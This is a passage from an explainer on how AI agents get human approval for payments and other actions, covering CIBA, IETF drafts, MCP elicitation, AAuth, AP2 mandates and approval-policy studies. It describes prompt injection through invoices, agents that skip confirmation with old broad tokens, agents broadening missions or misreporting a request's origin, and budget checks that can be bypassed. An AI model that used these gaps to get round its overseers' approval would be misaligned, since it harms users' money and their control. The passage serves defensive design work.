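Meanwhile, the server sends a prompt to Ana's phone. She unlocks the bank's app, reads the payment details and approves or declines the payment. Her answer goes straight to the server, so the agent can't change it.

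The agent keeps checking with the server for the result. Until Ana decides, the server returns a message that authorization is pending. If she declines or runs out of time, the agent receives an error. If she approves, it receives an access token, which it attaches to the payment request. CIBA also has two variants in which the agent doesn't check repeatedly. In one, the server notifies the agent when the result is ready, and in the other, it sends the token directly.

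The binding message, `K7-42` in this example, is a short text that appears both where the agent is running and on the phone, which helps Ana see that the two screens concern the same request. A bank should not use it as the description of the payment, because the agent supplies it and could send "Meyer Paper, €480" as the binding message but put a different account in the authorization details. The app has to generate its description from those details, for the same reason that ASU generates its card from the action description.

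A login hint is often just an email address, so software with access to the server could send Ana one prompt after another until she approves one by mistake. CIBA lets a server require each request to include a code the user knows, which prevents prompts from software she hasn't given the code to. Her own agent would need the code and could still send repeated prompts, so the server should also limit the number of prompts.

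### Why the token is not Ana's signature

After this exchange, the bank has good evidence for its own purposes, because its authorization server prompted Ana and issued a token for exactly one payment. But the server produced that token, and any signature on it is the server's. Ana's accountant could use a signed token to verify that the bank recorded an approval, but would have to trust the bank that Ana gave it.

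If she logged in with a passkey, her phone signed a challenge, but that signature covers the payment only if the bank computed the challenge from the authorization details, as ASU does from its action description. CIBA leaves the method of authentication to the server, so it allows this but doesn't require it.

*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a middle course, in which the access token includes a record, signed by the authorization server, of what the server displayed to the user and how the user confirmed it. The accountant could then check whether the displayed text matched the payment. But the record would still be the bank's account of what happened on Ana's phone, so it would not help her much in a dispute with the bank.

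### A click in the agent's window

Ana's agent may already have asked for her approval. Many harnesses show the proposed tool call with an "approve" button, and a developer might reasonably assume that one click is enough.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft published through the IETF, states that an agent "MUST NOT treat local UI confirmation alone as sufficient authorization". The authorization server makes the final decision, so the user's confirmation has to lead to a grant from that server, for example through CIBA, before the agent uses the protected service.

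The bank can't see what happened in the agent's window. Rosomakho and colleagues point out that confirmations inside an agent framework don't necessarily produce evidence that the service can check. The service can check a grant from the authorization server, which the agent can't create by writing in its own chat.

However, the rule is an instruction to the agent, and a compromised agent would ignore it. It protects Ana only if the bank refuses any payment that arrives without a token for that particular payment. Suppose the agent holds a token with the `make_payments` scope from last week. That token is also a genuine grant from an authorization server, so if the bank accepts it, the agent can skip the confirmation and the payment will still go through.

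It can also mean asking Ana twice, once in the agent's window and again on her phone. For payments, the harness could skip its own question, since only her answer on the phone counts.

Kasselman and colleagues also propose keeping the agent's credentials away from the language model, a protection that doesn't depend on Ana's attention. The harness holds the token and attaches it to requests. A malicious invoice could still lead the model to request the wrong payment, but not to reveal the token, because the token is never in the model's input.

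### When the bank discovers that it needs approval

Kasselman and colleagues recommend CIBA but doubt that it suits approvals in the middle of a task. The client starts a CIBA exchange, so the agent must already know that the action needs approval. Ana's agent may not know this, because the bank might require approval only for payments above €400 or to new accounts, and it learns the amount and the account only when the payment request arrives. Kasselman and colleagues write that further specification or design work may be needed.

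Rosomakho and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Kasselman draft, responded with a protocol that starts at the bank. In *Assembly Required*, Jeff Lombardo, another co-author of that draft, describes the change as replacing a client's request with one driven by the resource.

The agent first sends the payment in the ordinary way. The bank's payment service sees that it needs Ana's approval and refuses it for now, returning a signed challenge. For Ana's payment, the main contents might be:

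```
{
  "iss": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://login.bank.example",
  "exp": 1796464800,
  "txn": "97b1...",
  "authorization_details": [{"type": "payment", ...}],
  "reason": "First payment to this account",
  "act": {"sub": "ana-agent-17"}
}
```

These fields identify the payment service, the authorization server that should handle the challenge, the expiry time, the transaction, the payment, the reason for asking, and the agent that tried to pay.

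The agent passes the challenge to a client, such as an app on Ana's laptop, which checks the signature and sends the challenge to the authorization server. The server checks the signature again and asks Ana to approve the payment. If she does, the server issues a token with the same transaction identifier, and the agent repeats its payment request with that token. The agent can't alter the challenge without invalidating the bank's signature, and the client and server must ignore any description of the payment from the agent unless they can verify it.

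The main advantage over CIBA is that the bank writes the description and decides which fields to show Ana. With CIBA, the agent has to fill in the authorization details and might omit a field that the bank considers important. Here, the authorization server may narrow the bank's request but must not broaden it.

Someone other than the person running the agent can approve its request. If Ana's assistant ran the agent, the authorization server could ask Ana, the account owner, for approval. A company could require a manager's approval in the same way.

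The protocol leaves some protections up to each service. It requires short-lived tokens but only recommends single-use tokens for actions such as payments and sender-constrained tokens for high-impact actions. Anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can use it, but using a sender-constrained token also requires its rightful holder's secret key. The bank compares the second request with the authorization details rather than with a digest of the first request, so the agent can still change anything the details omit, such as an execution date. Services may add fields that tie the challenge to the whole request, but the draft doesn't define them.

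### Authorization and user prompts in MCP

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a tool server offers functions and the harness calls them. A company might run a server that connects agents to Ana's bank and offers `make_payment`. An MCP revision dated 28 July 2026 has succeeded the November 2025 one, and details may differ between them.

The November 2025 revision makes authorization optional. A tool server that uses authorization over the web acts as an OAuth resource server and must accept only tokens issued for that server, so a token for Ana's calendar won't work for her payments. If the token's scope is insufficient, the server can refuse the call and name the scope it needs, and the harness can ask Ana to grant it. These rules govern access to the server and don't require the token to specify a call's arguments, so a token with a `make_payments`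 scope satisfies them regardless of who is being paid.

A tool server can also ask the user a question while it handles a call. MCP's term for this is elicitation, and the server can do it in two ways.

In form mode, the server sends a message and a description of the fields it wants. The harness displays the form and returns "accept", "decline" or "cancel", with any values the user entered. The tool server writes the question, which is better than letting the model write it, but a compromised harness can still display a different question or invent Ana's answer, and the server can't detect either. The revision forbids servers from using forms to collect passwords or payment credentials, because these would also pass through the harness.

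In URL mode, the server supplies a web address and Ana opens the page in her browser. The page can require her to log in and can show the payment without relying on the harness, so it could serve as a trusted display. But "accept" means only that she agreed to open the page. A server that treated it as approval would pay before she had read anything. The server also has to check that the person using the page is the person whose agent made the call. Otherwise, someone could forward the link and have a stranger answer it.

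Neither mode produces a bound approval automatically. The tool server has to decide which calls need approval, store the arguments, compare them with what it later runs, and ensure that one answer doesn't cover two payments. A server can follow the protocol correctly without doing any of this. Kasselman and colleagues treat these prompts like any other click, so they still require the agent to get a grant from an authorization server before the sensitive action.

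### AAuth's server for the person

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, argues that agents need a different protocol. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) specifies his alternative, AAuth, in which every agent has its own cryptographic key and signs each request. Ana would also choose a person server, which represents her, keeps track of her agents and asks for her consent.

If Ana's bank supported AAuth, it could answer the agent's payment request with a signed statement of the access required. The agent would send this statement to Ana's person server. If she agreed, the server would issue a token that works only with the agent's key, and the agent would try the payment again. The bank could also add its own policy server to make the decision, and Ana's person server would then communicate with that server on the agent's behalf.

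This resembles the protocol by Rosomakho and colleagues, in which the bank also signs the request for approval. In their design, the bank selects an authorization server it trusts to ask Ana for approval, while in Hardt's, Ana chooses the server and can move to another provider. One server could then show her the requests from her bank, her email provider and her supplier's website, but it would also be an attractive target. Hardt acknowledges that a compromised person server could affect every agent it manages, and that a thief with its signing key could forge identity claims at every service that accepts it.

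AAuth's rules for the consent screen address the problem that an agent describes its own request. The person server must visually separate the bank's text from the agent's text and attribute the agent's text to the agent. Ana can ask the agent a question through the server, and Hardt recommends a limit of five rounds. Attribution may not be enough because, for the simulated approver that believed the agent, a trusted card helped only after Kodathala and colleagues removed the agent's explanation. Hardt deliberately keeps the agent's explanation on the screen.

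The main protocol describes the requested access with a scope. Approving exactly €480 would therefore depend on a companion draft, *Rich Resource Requests*, which provides for grants covering a single call.

Ana could also approve a mission, a description in ordinary language of what the agent intends to accomplish. Hers might be "pay Meyer Paper's invoice and send the receipt to my accountant". The person server would judge later requests against this text and the record of the agent's actions so far. The record might show that the agent had already paid the invoice, which a bank checking one request at a time could miss. But the text contains no account number, so a mission provides context for approvals and can't replace them. Hardt also warns that an agent could propose a modest mission and then broaden it in small steps, and advises servers to show the accumulated changes each time.

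Some actions never reach an outside service that could require a token. If the agent wants to delete files on Ana's laptop, AAuth lets it send the action's name and parameters to the person server and wait for "granted" or "denied". The protocol forbids the agent to continue after a denial, but no other party watches what it does on the laptop. Hardt makes the same point about the list of tools a person can approve in advance with a mission. The list records what the person agreed to, so a departure from it may show up later in the log, but it doesn't prevent the departure. The company that builds the agent's harness can enforce the list, and Ana influences local actions mainly by choosing that company.

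### Reusing OAuth or replacing it

Lombardo argues for reusing existing standards, saying that the field has "an assembly gap" rather than a gap in its standards. He and his co-authors treat an agent as a workload, a running program that needs an identity and credentials like any other. Companies already have systems that issue short-lived credentials to such programs. If every agent project invented its own tokens, they would build incompatible products and repeat mistakes. The group wants small additions where existing standards don't fit, as with approval in mid-task. Further work on this approach includes *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic that adapts the framework for platforms hosting many agents per customer.

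Liu and colleagues, who include Kasselman draft co-author Aaron Parecki, also combine existing OAuth extensions but rely much less on scopes. Their authorization details contain a short program in the policy language Rego, such as one that allows additions to a shopping cart up to an amount of 50, and the service runs this program on each request. If the service refuses a request, its response can specify the policy the agent would need. This is flexible, but a policy with a limit is a standing grant that several purchases could satisfy. The agent also submits the policy, so the authorization server has to explain to Ana what the code would permit. Liu and colleagues state that their framework defines no new protocol mechanisms, but four of its six components are companion drafts developed alongside it.

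Hardt argues for starting again because OAuth was designed for applications that register with a server in advance, while agents call services that their developers never anticipated. An OAuth client has a separate identifier at each server and no identity of its own, and its tokens usually work for anyone who steals them. The service receives tokens but doesn't sign a statement of what is being requested. Hardt gives the example of MCP, which adopted OAuth and immediately needed a way for agents to register automatically with every tool server.

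OAuth extensions now address several of these objections. Sender-constrained tokens protect against token theft, and Hardt accepts that they are the right choice for existing OAuth systems. Kasselman and colleagues point to a draft that lets a client publish its description at a web address and use that address as its identifier everywhere. MCP's November 2025 revision supports this method. The signed challenge from Rosomakho and colleagues lets the service help shape the request. AAuth still offers a single design that requires all of this, plus a server that acts for Ana instead of the bank. An OAuth deployment can include much the same protections, but most of them are optional.

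Hardt's criticism of RAR is harder to dismiss. Clients and servers have to agree on the type of each object and the meaning of its fields. That is manageable for one service, but an agent that uses hundreds of services might have to handle hundreds of vocabularies. Ana's payment is an easy case, since banks have good reason to agree on fields for amounts and account numbers. Agreeing on fields for "change the sharing settings of this folder" would be much harder. If the service writes the details, as in the signed challenge, the agent doesn't need to know the service's vocabulary, but the authorization server still has to interpret the details well enough to show Ana what she is approving.

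The two sides don't exclude each other. In an early text from March 2026, Hardt called OAuth the right choice where pre-registered clients, browser redirects and static scopes work well, and the September version lets services put AAuth in front of the OAuth systems they already have. The proposals have reached different stages:

| Proposal | How it obtains approval | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues | The authorization server asks, for example through CIBA | Adopted by an IETF working group and replaced in September 2026 by draft-ietf-wimse-aims |
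| Rosomakho and colleagues | The service issues a signed challenge | Individual draft, June 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues | The user consents to a policy, and the server signs a record | Individual draft, July 2026 |
| Hardt | The user's person server asks | Individual draft, revised 25 September 2026, with four exploratory implementations |

RAR and CIBA are finished specifications, so a bank could use them today for payments that it knows in advance will need approval. For approvals that come up mid-task, it would have to build on a draft or invent its own messages.

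Adoption by a working group makes a draft part of the group's official work, but the text can still change a great deal. The Kasselman draft was proposed for adoption at the IETF meeting in July 2026, where, according to the minutes, four people spoke in favour, two of them co-authors. One participant objected that the draft conflated definitions, and another asked whether it could separate agents from workloads. Later in the meeting, a third participant doubted that every agent is a workload, giving the example of one that has only a client identifier and a secret. An agent that Ana installed on her own laptop could easily be like that, with no company to issue it short-lived credentials.

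## Payments: signed mandates and limits on spending

Ana's bank can tie her approval to a single payment without waiting for the OAuth drafts to settle, and European law already requires this for many online payments. This requirement is less helpful when an agent spends money while Ana is away. For that situation, payment companies have designed mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay.

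### Dynamic linking

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the EU's rules for strong customer authentication. A payer has to use at least two of three things: something she knows (such as a PIN), something she has (such as a phone) and something she is (such as a fingerprint). Together they produce an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once. For remote payments, a rule called dynamic linking ties the code to the amount and payee that the payer sees and agrees to, so changing either invalidates the code.

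The bank must also protect the displayed information from tampering at every stage. If Ana authenticates on a multi-purpose device such as a phone, the bank has to limit the damage a compromised device could do, for example by running its software in a separate secure environment. This rule is especially relevant if her agent runs on the same phone.

Dynamic linking covers less than a full description of the action, since the code doesn't have to cover the invoice number or the execution date. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. If Ana approves a €510 batch, with €480 for Meyer Paper and €30 for a courier, the wording of the batch rule doesn't require the code to fix how the total is divided between them. According to a question submitted to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, a single batch file might contain thousands of account numbers,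 which no payer could realistically check.

### When the bank doesn't have to ask

The EBA says the duty to link a code to an amount and payee applies when the payer initiates a remote electronic payment. An agent that submits a transfer for Ana is arguably just the software she uses to initiate it, but the regulation, as amended in 2023, doesn't mention AI agents or address this point.

If the duty applies, it is hard to reconcile with a payment made in Ana's absence. She cannot see the amount of an invoice that hasn't arrived. Her bank would have to ask her when the agent tries to pay, or rely on an exemption. Three of the exemptions could fit her case:

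| Exemption | €480 to Meyer Paper | €30 to Meyer Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted payee | Yes, if Ana has put Meyer Paper on her bank's list | Yes, on the same condition |
| Recurring payment | Only in a series of equal payments | Only in a series of equal payments |
| Low-value payment, up to €30 | No | Yes, within a limit on earlier payments |

The exemptions allow the bank to skip strong authentication but don't require it to. Ana has to authenticate when she adds a trusted payee or starts a series of recurring payments. The trusted-payee exemption sets no maximum amount, so under that rule alone the bank could also let a €4,800 payment to Meyer Paper through without asking her to authenticate.

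The low-value exemption applies only if the payer's earlier remote payments since her last strong authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The bank must keep a running tally to apply this cumulative limit, and enforcing any monthly limit that Ana sets for her agent also requires one.

### AP2 and its two mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. Further standards work is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. AP2 is designed for purchases from merchants. It initially supported payment methods such as cards, with real-time bank transfers planned for later. Suppose Meyer Paper takes orders through AP2 and Ana pays by card.

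AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates what Ana is buying from how she pays. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that her agent may buy these goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. Either mandate can be closed, covering one particular purchase, or open, setting limits for purchases the agent has yet to choose.

| Mandate | Who signs it | Main contents | Who checks it |
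|---|---|---|---|
| Closed checkout | Ana if she is present, otherwise her agent | The merchant's signed order and its digest | Meyer Paper |
| Closed payment | Ana if she is present, otherwise her agent | The order's digest, payee, amount and card | Credential provider, card network and payment processor |
| Open checkout | Ana | Permitted merchants and goods, and the agent's public key | Meyer Paper |
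| Open payment | Ana | Limits on payees and amounts, and the agent's public key | Credential provider, card network and payment processor |

The credential provider, such as Ana's digital wallet, supplies the payment details. The payment processor handles card payments for Meyer Paper. One company may play several of these roles.

In AP2, either Ana or the company that provides her agent can sign a mandate, depending on the version used. In one version, Ana has a digital credential, and a trusted display signs with the credential's key after she agrees. In the other, the company signs with its own key after she consents. This second version is easier to set up because Ana needs no credential in advance, but anyone who checks a mandate has to trust the company. In a dispute, the mandate would then be the company's evidence that Ana agreed, rather than her own signature.

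### A purchase that Ana confirms

When Ana is present, the €480 purchase goes through these steps:

1. The agent puts together an order, and Meyer Paper signs it.
2. The agent drafts both closed mandates, each containing the digest of the signed order.
3. A trusted display shows Ana the mandates. She authenticates and agrees, and the display signs them.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
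5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to Meyer Paper, which compares the mandate with the current order.
6. The payment processor checks that the token is for this order and takes the payment.
7. The processor and Meyer Paper return signed receipts.

The core of the closed payment mandate might look like this:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "NivW...",
  "payee": {"id": "meyer-paper", "name": "Meyer Paper"},
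  "payment_amount": {"amount": 48000, "currency": "EUR"},
  "payment_instrument": {"id": "card-1", "type": "card"}
}
```

The amount is in cents. The `transaction_id` is the digest of Meyer Paper's signed order, and the checkout mandate contains the same digest. If Meyer Paper changes the price after Ana agrees, the new order has a different digest and the old mandates don't match it. The digest also prevents anyone from using the payment mandate for another order. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which describes how a related shopping protocol carries the mandates, says the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

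This closely resembles dynamic linking, with the contents of the order added. But according to AP2's specification, an ordinary online checkout can often replace the whole procedure when the user approves the final order. Ana could pay on Meyer Paper's website, for example. AP2 is more useful to her when she isn't there to approve the order.

### A purchase in Ana's absence

Here, the agent drafts open mandates with limits. Ana reviews and approves them on the trusted display, then leaves. When the agent later finds an order within those limits, it writes the closed mandates, signs them with its own key and presents them together with the open ones. Each open mandate specifies the agent's public key, so a thief can't use it without the agent's private key, as with a sender-constrained token.

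The companies that receive these mandates must check every limit with ordinary code, not with a language model. They must reject a mandate that contains a limit they don't recognize. If a company can't tell whether an order satisfies the limits, it can return an error that brings Ana back to approve the purchase herself.

The agent's signature shows only which agent made the choice. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker because it assumes nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. It suggests putting ordinary code between the language model and the signing key to check each closed mandate before signing it. Even if that code fails, the credential provider and Meyer Paper still have to check the limits.

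### €480, then €30

Suppose Ana wants her agent to spend up to €500 a month at Meyer Paper. AP2 has no constraint with exactly that meaning. Its `payment.budget` is a total for the life of the mandate and doesn't reset each month. Setting the permitted frequency to `MONTHLY` requires payments to be about a month apart, so it would block a second order in December even if Ana had plenty of budget left.

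She could instead sign a new mandate each month. December's might contain:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
     "allowed": [{"id": "meyer-paper", "name": "Meyer Paper"}]},
    {"type": "payment.agent_recurrence", "frequency": "ON_DEMAND"},
    {"type": "payment.budget", "max": 500.00, "currency": "EUR"},
    {"type": "payment.reference", "conditional_transaction_id": "..."}
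  ],
  "cnf": {"jwk": "the agent's public key"},
  "exp": 1798761600
}
```

The last constraint ties this mandate to Ana's open checkout mandate, and the expiry time is the end of December.

AP2 defines the limit for a single payment in cents, but it gives no unit for the budget, and its example budget, `1000.00`, appears to be in dollars. If a developer set a budget of `50000` to mean €500, another company's software could allow €50,000 of spending.

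Let *s* be the amount already spent under the mandate, *a* the new payment and *B* the budget. The rule is to accept the payment only if

s + a ≤ B

and then to add *a* to *s*. If the agent pays €480 on 3 December and tries to pay €30 on 17 December, the result depends on whether anyone has stored *s*:

| Payment | With a running total | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| €480 | 0 + 480 = 480, accepted | 480 is under 500, accepted |
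| €30 | 480 + 30 = 510, refused | 30 is under 500, accepted |
| Amount spent | €480 | €510 |

Without the total, the agent could overspend by ten euros, which would hardly worry Ana, but it could also spend €480 every day until the mandate expired, and each payment would pass.

Kodathala and colleagues found this dependence when they tested version 0.2.0 of AP2's reference software. The software checks a budget against a record of past use that the calling program supplies. If the developer doesn't store past payments and add them up, two payments that are each under the budget both pass, even if their total exceeds it. The researchers consider this a problem for companies that integrate the software, not a break in the signed mandate. The specification requires the running total, but a signature can't supply it, because the mandate Ana signed on 1 December contains no record of what happened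 on 3 December.

### Who keeps the total

The credential provider is better placed than the agent to track spending against the limit because it sees each payment mandate before issuing a token. The agent receives the receipts and should subtract each payment from what it may still spend, but a compromised agent could ignore them.

Even then, one provider has to see every payment. If Ana's mandate allowed cards from two providers, the first might record €480 and the second €30, and neither would know that the total was €510. She could avoid this by allowing only one card, or the two providers could share a record.

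The provider must also check and update the total in one indivisible step, for the same reason a gateway must do so with a single-use approval. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), an analysis of AP2's first version, found that retries and simultaneous requests strain the protocol's assumptions about how agents use mandates. It proposed that the checking software keep its own record and tie each mandate to its context with a single-use value, which added about 3.8 milliseconds.

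Version 0.2 of AP2 forbids an agent to sign a purchase that overlaps an earlier one under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the earlier one was rejected. This rule applies to the agent, the least trusted party in AP2. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but the specification doesn't require them to.

The budget rule adds each approved payment to the total but has no step for subtracting refunds. If Meyer Paper refunded the €480, a provider that followed the rule literally would still leave Ana's agent with only €20 for December. This is inconvenient, but it doesn't let the agent overspend.

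### Mastercard and Visa

Mastercard's specification, Verifiable Intent, records what a user authorized as a chain of signed constraints, according to Kodathala and colleagues. This seems much like AP2's open and closed mandates, but the parties use the record differently. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on attacks against AP2, describes Verifiable Intent as after-the-fact proof that supports disputes rather than a way to prevent a bad payment.

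AP2's mandates can also serve as evidence in a dispute. An adjudicator recomputes the digest of Meyer Paper's order, checks both mandates and matches them with the receipts. AP2 requires companies to check the mandates before they complete the purchase, too. If Ana's agent tried to exceed her €500 limit, a credential provider that keeps a running total should stop the payment. If the payment went through anyway, the mandates and receipts could help her recover the money.

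Visa has published a design that is closer to asking Ana on her phone. A risky request triggers a push notification, and her approval signs a summary of the request. Visa released the design as a defensive publication, which makes an idea public to stop others from patenting it, so it isn't evidence that Visa offers such a service.

### What formal analysis can establish

Jiang and co-authors examined several of these protocols in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) using Tamarin, which Kodathala and colleagues also used for their gateway. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the study found consistency issues in AP2 and three other protocols. Those three are evidently x402, MPP and ACP, which *Signed but Unbound* (2026) lists with AP2 as protocols that researchers have verified in Tamarin.

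*Signed but Unbound* argues that earlier studies of AP2 protect the mandate but don't address what a signed payment credential permits once it has left the agent. Ana's mandate, for example, might match one order exactly while the credential that moves her money could pay for something else. Researchers studying agent payments have identified this kind of substitution and proposed adding a digest of the request to the signed payment data. AP2 requires the payment processor to check that a credential matches the order. It suggests putting the closed payment mandate inside the credential but doesn't require a particular method.

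When Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2's mandates directly, its checks rejected every attempt they made to have a mandate cover a different payment. The amount is a single whole number, so a second, negative amount can't hide part of it. The software also compares payees by identifier, so a misleading name can't redirect the money.

The sample approval card is weaker because it shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, without limiting its length or handling invisible characters. Two payees with different identifiers can therefore look the same to Ana, even though the software always distinguishes them.

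### A valid mandate for the wrong purchase

A mandate protects the details of a purchase only once somebody has signed it. By then, the agent has read product descriptions, compared prices and exchanged messages with the merchant, and anyone who influenced those steps may have influenced the purchase. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, conclude from a study of AP2 version 0.2 that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a payment reflects what the user intended.

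The researchers identified 48 threats across five ways of arranging the agents and their tools, and rated eight as high-risk in at least one arrangement. The ratings assume the companies involved have added no defences of their own. No complete AP2 system was publicly available, so the researchers built one and demonstrated all eight threats on it. Their results show that the problems can occur, but not how often they would occur in a commercial service with fraud monitoring.

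Some arrangements remove an independent check. If Ana's agent and Meyer Paper's agent get their product data from the same outside tool, one error can enter both their records. The digests will then match, but they will prove only that both parties signed the same wrong order. In an online marketplace, Ana's mandate may name the marketplace while a seller she has never heard of supplies the paper.

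Adding more signatures doesn't help with this. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* observes that AP2, Verifiable Intent and similar systems authenticate the parties or tie records together, but don't inspect what the merchant tells the agent.

AP2's designers, who were not responding to Aviv and colleagues, accept in their documentation that prompt injection may lead an agent to choose a bad product. They argue that the limits in an open mandate still bound the worst result. Ana's December mandate could cost her at most €500, all of it paid to Meyer Paper, provided that someone keeps track of the total spent.

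That guarantee is useful, but it depends on limits that the agent drafted. If Ana asked for €500 and the agent wrote €5,000, she is protected only if she notices the extra zero on the trusted display. The limits also have to be narrow enough to prevent unwanted purchases. If they name only a payee and a budget, the agent could spend the whole €500 on paper that doesn't fit her printer. She could list the acceptable products and quantities in the checkout mandate, but AP2's current rule requires each order to match the entire list. If she listed ten boxes, the agent couldn't order five now and five later.

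## Choosing which actions need a person

Payments are a small part of what Ana's agent does. In an ordinary week it may also read hundreds of emails, file receipts, tidy folders and answer suppliers, so she can't study an approval card for every action. An approval policy is a set of rules for which actions the enforcement point runs immediately, which it sends to a person for approval and which it refuses.

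### Allow, ask or deny

Asking Ana about an action is worthwhile, roughly, when

p × q × L > c

where *p* is the chance that she wouldn't want the action, *q* is the chance that she would notice this on the card, *L* is the loss if the action ran, and *c* is the cost of interrupting her. Nobody knows these values exactly, but they explain what policies look at. A permanent deletion or a large payment has a high *L*, and a new recipient raises *p*. Ana's policy might contain these rules:

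| Feature | Allow | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Move a file to the recycle bin | Delete a file permanently | Delete the whole accounts folder |
| Amount | Pay up to €100 | Pay €480 | Pay more than €5,000 |
| Recipient | Email her accountant | Email a new address | Email an address she has blocked |
| Data sensitivity | Read supplier invoices | Read her bank transactions | Send a password to anyone |
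| Origin | A task Ana started | A task that runs on a schedule | A task that an incoming email started |

When an action falls under several rules, the strictest should apply. For example, a €30 payment to a new supplier is small, but the stricter rule for unfamiliar recipients should still apply. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, checks its "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and uses the first match. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software enforces these rules, so prompts can't change them.

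Applying the policy also requires knowing what each tool does. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools into categories based on their names, descriptions and inputs. In a simulation where the user had banned one category of action, the program failed to block 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so ordinary error rates may be lower. Ana's agent uses only a few tools, so a person could classify them by hand.

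### The agent's claim that Ana asked

Origin is the hardest feature to establish because the agent is often the one reporting it. An agent misled by an invoice may report that Ana requested a payment. ASU, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, shows the claimed origin on the card and marks it as unverified. Its developers don't count rules based on the claimed origin as a defence. In one of their scenarios, the agent claimed the user had asked it to save something to its memory. The policy allowed such writes without approval, so the attack succeeded whatever approval design the gateway used.

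A harness can do better by recording which messages came from Ana's own logged-in session. But even a real request from the user may not cover what the agent does. Anthropic describes a case where a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Similarly, Ana did ask the agent to pay Meyer Paper, but the account number came from the invoice.

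### DelegationBench

A developer could leave the decision to the agent and instruct it to ask when appropriate. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how well language models make this choice. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission ("May I pay €480?"), ask for missing information ("Which of your two accounts should I use?"), or refuse.

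The benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo it, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the agent either moves a generated image to the recycle bin or deletes it permanently. Some other scenarios test whether alarming words such as "permanently delete" mislead a model when the file is disposable.

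Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and at least two of them agreed on 149. Nearly all the majority labels were "act" or "ask for permission", with only eight for missing information and one for refusal. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about when models should refuse.

Pochampally ran ten models from five families on every scenario five times. They matched the students' majority label in 50.6% to 73.4% of cases. These four show the range:

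| Model | Matched the label | Acted when the students would not | Held back when the students would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 58.8% | 25.8% |

Agreement with the students was a poor measure of judgement. Pochampally's simple keyword rule matched the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule's answer changed in only nine of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models responded in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of them.

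When the user's instruction no longer asked for the action, every model became at least 78 percentage points less likely to take it. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, which is a good reason for Ana to have a fixed rule about emails to strangers.

All ten models also asked the user less often when they had to do the work themselves. In a follow-up with 48 of the scenarios, they received the task and simulated tools instead of a proposed action to judge, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a model's answers about hypothetical actions are weak evidence that it will stop and ask Ana.

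Written rules helped a great deal. Three models scored between 97.3% and 100% when an explicit policy determined the correct decision. Rules this clear can often be written as ordinary code, which applies them even when an invoice has misled the model.

### How often people approve

People using Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

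A controlled study gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than Ana does with her own money.

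Yan's participants were much more careful. Those who decided on every action refused about 60% of the ones that went beyond the user's request. But they had only 18 plainly worded requests, whereas the testers saw technical commands and sometimes dozens of prompts. Both studies used artificial tasks, and their different results suggest that approval rates vary by product.

Some people stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The reports don't show how common such damage is, but they show that it can result from asking for approval too often.

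### A simulation of tired approvers

Kodathala and colleagues used a simulation to explore which requests are worth a person's attention. Each session had ten tasks, and every prompt made the simulated approver more likely to approve the next one. With their central settings, they got these results:

| The policy asks about | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
| Everything | 35% |
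| Only amounts and new payees | 31% |

The researchers assumed this model of fatigue and didn't measure it in people. Other assumptions change the order of the policies, so the selective policy's small advantage is not evidence that Ana should adopt it. The result is more useful for showing where risk remains. Of the selective policy's 31%, 25 percentage points came from actions it allowed without asking. The policy asked the approver less often but missed attacks that involved neither money nor a new payee.

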